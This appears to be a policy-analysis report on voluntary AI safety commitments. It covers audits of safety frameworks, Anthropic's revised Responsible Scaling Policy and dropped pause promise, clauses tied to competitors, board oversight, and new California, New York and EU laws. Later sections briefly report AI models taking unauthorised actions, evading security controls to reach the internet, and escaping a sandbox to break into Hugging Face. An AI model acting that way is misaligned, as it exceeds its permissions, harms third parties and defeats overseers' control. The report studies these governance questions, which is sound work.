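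### What the frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the practice and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%.

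A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve companies had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance: who decides, who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment: security, safeguards, monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification: known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
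| Risk analysis: how much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |

The 54% figure probably overstates what a company could easily achieve, because taking the highest of twelve scores on every criterion also selects the cases in which the scorers were generous. Suppose twelve equally good frameworks each deserve 20% on every criterion, but the scorers give 10% or 25% depending on how they read an ambiguous sentence. The combined score would be 25%, although no framework is better than the others.

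The differences between the four parts are more informative. Nobody has a good method for estimating how likely a new model is to cause a catastrophe, so even the best provisions on risk analysis score poorly. A management theorist could attribute those scores to a lack of knowledge, but that would not explain low scores for risk officers and internal audits, which require no new science. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

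These governance provisions cost little money, but they give someone other than the chief executive a say in whether to release a model, so they could create what Tsebelis calls veto players. Stelling and colleagues found that it was often unclear who made the final decision or could block it. Companies therefore seem to leave out provisions that would limit their discretion, as well as those they do not know how to carry out. An estimate of misfit that counts only staff and computing power would omit this loss of discretion.

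The scores are closer to a measure of depth, in Downs and colleagues' sense, than of compliance. A score of 18% does not mean that a company kept 18% of its promises, because the signatories at Seoul never promised to meet aviation standards. A company with a vague framework can follow it fully and still score low.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, a criterion close to the Seoul promise to set risk thresholds. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, so an outsider can confirm that the threshold exists but could not tell whether a model had crossed it.

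The scores also depend on who wrote and judged the documents. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, but Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write its framework. Google DeepMind scored 20%, just below Meta's 21%, partly because Google used more discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch's broader assessment of safety practices, which Stelling and colleagues cite, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, so firm wording is poor evidence of what a company does.

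### What companies disclosed about the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring what companies do. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses in its AI systems. They searched the sixteen signatories' own publications up to the end of 2024, but did not use news reports or leaks. A company scored a point only if they found a document showing it had done what the indicator described.

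Wang and colleagues had two team members separately score all 480 pairs of company and indicator. The two agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so many of the scores required judgement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53%, and companies ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. A company with a low score may still have kept its promises, because only the public reporting commitment requires companies to disclose anything.

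The next table gives the average for each commitment, with Frontier Model Forum members shown separately. The percentages are based on Wang and colleagues' scores, but the entries for cost and visibility are rough judgements.

| Commitment | Cost | Visible to outsiders | All 16 | 6 Forum members | 10 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks for audio and images | None for companies that generate neither | Yes | 92% | 100% | 88% |
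| Public reports on models | Low to moderate | Yes | 64% | 81% | 54% |
| Research on societal risks | Low, since most efforts count | Partly | 55% | 75% | 43% |
| Information sharing | Low for joining a forum | Partly | 53% | 83% | 35% |
| Red-teaming | Moderate to high | Only if published | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Low | Yes | 35% | 50% | 27% |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | Low | Yes | 34% | 75% | 10% |
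| Security of model weights | High | Hardly | 23% | 44% | 10% |

The high score for watermarks is misleading because only seven of the sixteen companies had models that produce audio or images, and Wang and colleagues gave the other nine the points automatically. Without this commitment, the overall average falls from 53% to 47%.

The paper is inconsistent about the average score for model weight security. Its abstract and the abstract in the conference proceedings both give 17%, but the scores for individual companies average 22.9%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which sells data software to governments and businesses. Sixteen companies were scored on three indicators, for a possible total of 48 points. The table of scores gives Palantir all three of its points, which brings the total to 11, or 22.9%. Without those points, the total is 8, or 16.7%. Wang and colleagues apparently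 rescored Palantir without updating the abstract or the introduction, which still lists it among eleven companies with 0%. The higher figure is the better one to use, and ten companies scored 0%.

Forum members averaged 74.4% and the other companies 40.7%. The scoring method explains a little of this gap, because a company could earn a point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and Forum membership usually counted. That point was one of 30, so it accounts for about 3 of the 34 percentage points.

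Companies that signed earlier also scored higher. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged about 45%. Apple signed in July 2024, only five months before evidence collection ended. This comparison largely repeats the one between Forum members and other companies, because the July 2023 group consists of the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the September group's average. That is only one company, but its score suggests that signing early mattered less than whatever the Forum members have in common.

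### Promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the latest edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff used public documents and a survey to collect evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, and the institute averaged their grades. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator.

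Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta scored 1.32, and no other company reached 1. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies the institute had also graded in December 2025, Meta got a higher grade, four got a lower grade and three got the same grade. Small changes mean little because the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer.

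The index partly measures cooperation with the institute. Its indicators include whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed a call, promoted by the institute, to prohibit superintelligence. The five companies that answered the survey also took the first five places. They may take safety more seriously than the others, or they may simply have given the reviewers more information to credit.

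The reviewers found that no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and that almost none had a fully independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after the model had been in broad internal use for some time. The reviewers also judged the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba to be inconsistent with their policies, much like the "compliance theatre" that interviewers described under the Whistleblower Directive.

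The most important finding for predicting compliance was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause unilaterally if a model approached a dangerous threshold. Some now make their response depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess the frameworks, so its grades in that domain do not independently confirm those of Stelling and colleagues. Readers can rely less on trust in the reviewers for the finding on pauses, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened without a clear justification. xAI, the only other company in the index with a framework, had removed specific capability thresholds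 between its draft and final versions.

A promise to pause is probably the most burdensome one a company can make, and openly weakening it may have harmed these companies less than keeping or breaking it. The conditions about competitors resemble the one TikTok attached to its fact-checking commitments. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of pausing, but only if companies in several countries stopped together under terms that others could verify.

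Meanwhile, the same companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. A framework can therefore improve on most of 65 criteria even as the company drops its most demanding promise. California's SB 53 may encourage both fuller frameworks and weaker promises, because it requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

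### Cost, capacity and monitoring

EU governments followed easy recommendations more fully than hard ones, and the AI audits mostly show the same pattern. The best comparison is within public reporting, because companies could report every item in the same document, where each would be equally visible. All sixteen White House signatories reported what their models can do, which also helps promote the models, but seven reported on risks to society and only five on safety evaluations. All sixteen also joined a forum for sharing information, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that gave a government body access to their models.

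The results on safety evaluations also reflect both cost and type of company. Five of the six Forum members reported such evaluations, and none of the other ten companies did. Such testing would be far from the existing work of a company that mainly builds products on other people's models. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for giving the same commitments to companies with very different businesses. But cost still seems to matter among the Forum members, whose businesses are more alike, since securing model weights was their lowest-scoring commitment too.

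Some promises that are easy to keep also scored poorly. Half of the companies scored 0% on rewards for reporting weaknesses, although many software companies already run such schemes. The low score on the commitment to address society's greatest challenges is partly due to how Wang and colleagues divided it into three indicators. No company met the one on helping citizens to understand AI, and the average on the other two was 53%. A commitment's average score can therefore depend as much on how strict its indicators are as on how hard the promise is to keep.

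Capacity is harder to judge. Company size explains little of the variation in the White House scores. Among the ten companies outside the Forum, the five with tens of thousands of employees (Adobe, Apple, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce) averaged 40.7%, the same as the five smaller ones. Anthropic, much smaller than any of those five large companies, scored 80%. But total staff is a poor measure of administrative capacity, which depends on how many people work on the commitment, and none of the audits counts those people. EU researchers had the same difficulty with general scores for government effectiveness.

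The audits cannot test whether monitoring improves compliance, because they depend on the same disclosures that make monitoring possible. If outsiders cannot see whether companies keep a commitment, it will score badly even when they do. Weight security is the clearest example, since describing defences in detail may help an attacker. The Future of Life Institute does not try to assess spending on weight security, because companies rarely disclose it.

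Disclosure can also make companies look better than they are. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They were stricter with Salesforce, which claimed credit for a scheme that rewards people for finding security flaws but received no point because it did not say that the scheme covered AI.

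People can respond to a reward for reporting weaknesses only if they know about it, so a company without a public scheme almost certainly has no scheme of much use. Scores on this commitment therefore help to separate what companies do from what they disclose. Forum members scored 75% and the other companies 10%, the widest gap on any of the eight commitments, so the members' lead is unlikely to come only from publishing more.

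The eight companies that appear in both studies rank in a similar order on their frameworks and on their disclosed practice. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. This may be because companies that promise more also do more, or because some companies write more documents of every kind.

None of this shows that the commitments changed what companies did. Several companies had published safety frameworks before they signed at Seoul, and four of them founded the Frontier Model Forum in the same month that they signed the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues searched for actions since the beginning of 2023, which includes half a year before anyone signed. Their scores do not distinguish practices that began after the promise from those that already existed, so the scores could be high even if the commitments had no effect.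 An auditor could reduce this problem by dating each practice and counting only those that began after the company signed. Also comparing signatories with developers that never signed, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, would give stronger evidence, although those developers differ from the signatories in many other ways.

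## How individual AI commitments were revised, delayed or missed

An audit shows where companies stand at one moment, but the history of a single commitment also shows when a company changed it and what the company was about to do at the time. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the best-documented history, because the company publishes each version with a list of changes.

### The promise to pause

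The policy, which Anthropic adopted in September 2023, required a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time and ASL-3 to the next level of risk. Anthropic promised to stop building more capable models or delay their release if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

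Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, described only the first AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in detail, so nobody could estimate at the time what complying with it would require. Anthropic committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Outsiders could read the policy, but the company ran the tests and decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. No law penalised a breach, so the main risk to Anthropic was damage to its reputation.

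The update page that Anthropic (2026) maintains lists four shortfalls from the first year:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some test tasks named in the policy without amending the policy.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.
- Tests in one field were not designed to show the required safety margin.

Anthropic judged that none of these had made its models meaningfully less safe. Outsiders would have struggled to discover most of them, so disclosing them is some evidence of good faith. But in three of the four cases, the company also changed or clarified the rule in version 2.0. For example, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

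### The safeguards of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, although its tests had not settled whether a model had crossed the threshold that required them. The safeguards were mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using Anthropic's models to make chemical or biological weapons. The company developed classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers, and tightened security.

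This is the clearest case of a company keeping a demanding commitment, one that required real work but didn't threaten its business. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 (2026) credits the policy with pushing the company to build stronger safeguards and describes the costs as "reasonable". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has stressed how much effort the safeguards took.

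Anthropic also relaxed two related requirements shortly before they would have applied. On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1, it dropped its commitment to specify the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below because, it said, dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels. On 14 May, in version 2.2, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at this level came from many users getting around the safeguards.

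Both reasons may be sound. But because Anthropic amended its policy within weeks of the deadline, an auditor who compared the company's practice only with the version in force would have found no breach.

### Version 3.0

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to build or release potentially catastrophic models until its safeguards made the risks acceptable. On 24 February 2026 it removed this promise to pause, a change Williams and Freund also note.

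The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include a promise to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For later levels, Anthropic had also committed to security that could keep state-backed hackers from stealing a model, but it now only recommends this for the industry.

Anthropic added two kinds of document to compensate. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated public goals, which the company says are not "hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of its models, including some models it uses only internally, and explain why it decided to go ahead.

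The company gave three main reasons for the change. First, the thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. For example, the research institute RAND had described its highest security standard as "currently not possible".

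Management theorists see ambiguity and lack of capacity as common causes of non-compliance. These could explain a failure by Anthropic to build the safeguards, but they explain less well why it dropped its commitment to pause, since any company can stop training a model. Competition made pausing too great a disadvantage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

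### Broken promise or honest correction

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends the change in a personal capacity. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers did not accept similar limits. He concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the company was "binding [itself] to the mast".

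Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to Anthropic's new policy but became more favourable. They saw three options for a company that could not build the required safeguards in time: pause and fall behind, keep the promise on paper but use an exception to proceed, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. They consider the Risk Reports a real gain in transparency, but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

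The case against Anthropic rests largely on what its employees had told people about its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz describes a critic complaining that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic. Mowshowitz argues that people relied on such assurances when deciding whether to support the company, and that breaking them makes future agreements between companies and governments harder.

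Mowshowitz and Habryka nevertheless think it was right to abandon the old policy. Habryka calls it unworkable and says that Anthropic should never have published it. But they argue that a company should face consequences for breaking a promise, even when it has good reasons. Without such consequences, outsiders can learn little from a promise about what the company will do.

The two sides disagree about whether the commitment was "broken", but both accept that the text allowed revision and that people at Anthropic presented the pause as firmer than the text. Predictions of compliance have to allow for both facts. A forecaster who predicted in 2023 that Anthropic would not openly violate its pause commitment would have been right, but would have missed that the commitment would not last three years.

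Revising the policy seems to have done Anthropic little harm. Newspapers reported a retreat and critics said they had lost trust, but the Future of Life Institute still ranked Anthropic first in July. Anthropic's shares began trading in November in a record-breaking debut, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). This fits the earlier calculation, in which openly weakening a promise was the option that harmed a company least. It doesn't show that the revision did no harm, since nobody knows how Anthropic would have fared without it.

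### What happened to the new commitments

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research; stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
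| 3.3 | 26 May | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the threshold for automated AI research again; required unredacted Risk Reports to go to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance |

These changes went in both directions. Version 3.2 strengthened outside oversight, while version 3.4 reduced the number of employees entitled to see everything.

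Anthropic has kept the new promises that outsiders can check most easily. It published its first Risk Report in February and another, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in August, within the six-month limit. By April it had met two Roadmap goals, but these only required it to launch research projects and complete an internal report, which is easier than achieving a result. A third, harder goal was to develop an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that matched everything participants in its public reward scheme could find. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, but by its own assessment in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal in October, almost three months early.

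Anthropic also kept a newer promise. In the autumn of 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to that of employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that this work has begun. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR, which reported in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

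### The threshold that Anthropic crossed

The threshold for automated AI research matters most for judging version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic considers it met if AI could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if automated AI research appears to be doubling the pace of progress. At that point, the policy recommends that the industry have security against theft by the strongest attackers and strong evidence that a model has no dangerous goals.

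*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about the direction of the company's research.

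Anthropic announced that it had reached one of the most serious thresholds in its policy less than nine months after it removed its promise to pause. Under the old rules, if it had reached a similar threshold without the required safeguards, Anthropic would have had to pause, use its exception for competitors or break its promise.

The announcement also supports one argument for the new version. Williams and Freund had explained that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring a threshold crossed, and the company made that declaration once less depended on it. Legal risk is another possible reason, since Anthropic made the statement in a prospectus and companies can face liability for misleading investors.

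### Pausing without a promise

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training in some environments after its models took unauthorised actions, although critics had expected it to rarely slow down once nothing obliged it to. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and gained access to the internet, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

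On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its security was not good enough by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

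These delays are evidence against the view that a company will slow down only if it has promised to. Mowshowitz had said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period and gave up something important to do so. Six weeks may or may not meet that test, but it is still a real delay, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

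A voluntary pause is less useful to outsiders than a commitment because the company chooses when it starts, how long it lasts and what ends it. Anthropic said in November that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times links the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors, the same pressure that made the original promise hard to keep.

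### Clauses about competitors

Several companies have written exceptions into their frameworks for when rivals take less care. Anthropic has widened its exception over time. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In version 2.0 it covered any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 made weaker safeguards the default, with stronger ones promised only under certain conditions.

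The table compares these clauses with those in the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

| Framework | What rivals do | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (September 2023) | Threaten imminent catastrophe through reckless development | May loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 (October 2024) | Pass a threshold, or come close, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
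| Google DeepMind, version 2 (February 2025) | Fail to adopt similar protections | May take this into account in deciding whether to apply its own |
| Meta (February 2025) | Release models that already make the same harm possible | May find that its model falls below the threshold, which counts only harm the model would uniquely enable |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements after confirming that the risks have changed and saying so publicly |
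| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Fall clearly behind, or all have strong safeguards | Must delay its own models if necessary |

OpenAI's clause is among the easier to check, because a rival must have released a system and OpenAI must announce its decision. The clause also requires OpenAI to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's condition is vaguer, because outsiders cannot tell how many rivals would have to fall short. Meta's 2025 framework needs no separate exception, because each powerful model a rival releases can make the next model less "unique".

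Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains two promises to delay. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

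Neither promise covers the situation in which competitive pressure is strongest, when one careless competitor is close behind. If three companies were about to build highly capable models and only two of them had excellent safeguards, Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it would have no clear lead and not every rival would be careful. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it has not promised to.

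If one company weakens its commitments, clauses like these can lead others to do the same, and the first company can cite the others' exceptions as proof that it had little choice.

### Two disputes over timing

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller report at the end of April. Critics pointed out that Google had promised the White House public reports on significant new models. Google replied that the March version was experimental and that it would provide documentation once the model was generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them.

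The dispute is about what counts as a release. A delay of a few weeks is short by the standards of EU directives, but a report is useful mainly because it lets outsiders see the tests before many people use the model. Publishing would have taken little work if Google had already completed the tests. Ambiguity therefore explains the dispute better than the work involved does. A clearer rule could have settled it, such as a promise to publish a report on the first day the public can use a model, whatever the company calls that version.

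xAI's delay is harder to attribute to ambiguity. The company published a draft framework in time for the Paris summit in February 2025 and said that it would issue a revised version within three months. The date passed in May without any acknowledgement on its official channels, although the Midas Project drew attention to it. The final version came in August, more than three months late. xAI had set this deadline itself, and writing a document costs little compared with training a model.

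xAI's delay looks more like what Falkner and colleagues called neglect, in which nobody with authority treats a task as urgent. Veto players are not an obvious explanation, because Elon Musk controls the company and few people could have blocked the framework. xAI did not publish it quickly after public criticism, but it did eventually publish one, unlike several other Seoul signatories.

### Boards, committees and trusts

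Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy. The board must approve these changes and must also consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose the company's directors. The board is therefore a veto player on revisions, while the trust has influence but no formal veto.

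For decisions about models, the formal powers depend on the company's reasoning:

| Decision | Whose approval the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Change the policy | Board, after consulting the trust |
| Accept a normal Risk Report and the plans that follow from it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Accept a Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks | Chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board and trust |
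| Choose outside reviewers for a Risk Report | Trust, after the company consults the board |

The safeguard in the third row is the most promising. A company needs the agreement of two more bodies if it justifies a risky release by arguing that others would cause the harm anyway, which is the easiest excuse for such a release. According to Tsebelis's theory, the extra approvals should make these releases harder. But the company's own staff write the report, so they have considerable influence over whether it relies on that argument.

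The board did not prevent the removal of the pause commitment. Semafor reported that one board member publicly defended the new version as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". A veto player slows change only if it disagrees with the proposal, so a board that shares the executives' view of competition adds little protection.

Anthropic's changelog shows no case in which the board or the trust blocked a weakening, but it lists only the changes that the company adopted, so a blocked one might not appear. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic had no plan to release an internal system called "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than its best public model. This does not prove that the board or the trust used a veto, because executives can make such a decision themselves.

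OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company meets its safety requirements. In 2025 the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever done so, citing confidentiality. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee never objects or the company resolves its objections in private. Publishing the number of releases the committee has delayed, without naming the models, would help clarify this.

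A board can also have less power in practice than it has formally. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. This showed that employees and investors can hold something close to a veto over the board, although the dispute was not publicly about blocking a particular release.

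## Forecasts for the commitments now in force

Boards and trusts can restrain a company only from the inside, and outsiders rarely learn whether they do. In 2026, California and the EU gained the power to penalise the largest AI developers, and New York will gain it in January 2027. Six companies have also made new promises to the White House.

| Instrument | Main duties | Key dates | Largest penalty |
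|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Register; publish a framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents | Commission can fine since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher |
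| White House accord | Form a safety team, hire an auditor, set minimum standards | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |

### State laws

SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must write, publish and comply with its own framework, but the law does not set a level of safety that the framework must meet.

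Under SB 53, a company may still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore penalises breaches but handles revisions on a comply-or-explain basis. This gives a company that expects to miss a burdensome promise a legal reason to revise it first.

SB 53 is stricter about reports on new models. A company must publish its report no later than when it makes the model available for others to use. Google argued in 2025 that it could document Gemini 2.5 Pro later because the public version was experimental. That argument would be harder to make under SB 53, which has no exception for experimental versions.

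The Midas Project made the first public allegation of a breach in February 2026, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex a high cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. But it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive test for whether a model could work that way.

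California's Attorney General, the only official who can sue under SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state does not appear to have fined anyone under the law. If OpenAI's defence works, other companies will have a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate.

California's AI law requires developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had no duty to report this to the state. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers models that deceive their developer, but excludes tests designed to provoke deception. A lawyer could argue that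 the exclusion did not apply because OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, not to deceive, but the state would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments narrowed the incident-reporting duty by limiting some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. New York cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Fisher Phillips, *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, 2025). Downs and colleagues warned that high compliance can reflect undemanding rules, and a perfect record of incident reporting in California would be an example.

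California also has powers outside SB 53. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is examining OpenAI's part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report. OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments when it restructured in 2025, and this may give Bonta more leverage than SB 53 does.

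New York's law copies much of California's but gives companies less time to report critical incidents. The 72 hours begin when a company determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so, according to the bill text from the New York State Senate (2026). Large developers must also file a statement that identifies their main owners. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new state office can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file the statement. The office can also write further rules more freely than California's regulators can.

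The new office has little capacity so far. It made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and opened registration on 10 November. A week later, the state's Attorney General announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). New York may therefore catch companies that fail to register long before it can judge whether they follow their frameworks, much as missing laws are much easier to detect than bad ones in the EU.

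Illinois has gone furthest on verification. Its SB 315 takes effect in 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). No other state required such audits when the governor signed the bill.

### The EU's code and first inquiries

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. Following the Code of Practice published in July 2025 is one way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and, in most cases, have independent evaluators test the model. They must also report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. Such breaches are much closer to the Hugging Face incident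 than anything covered by SB 53.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. But a company that doesn't sign, or that later leaves, must still comply with the AI Act and show by other means that it does. Twitter, by contrast, could drop its promises on disinformation by leaving the code that contained them. The Code's safety chapter is therefore closer to a directive than most voluntary commitments are.

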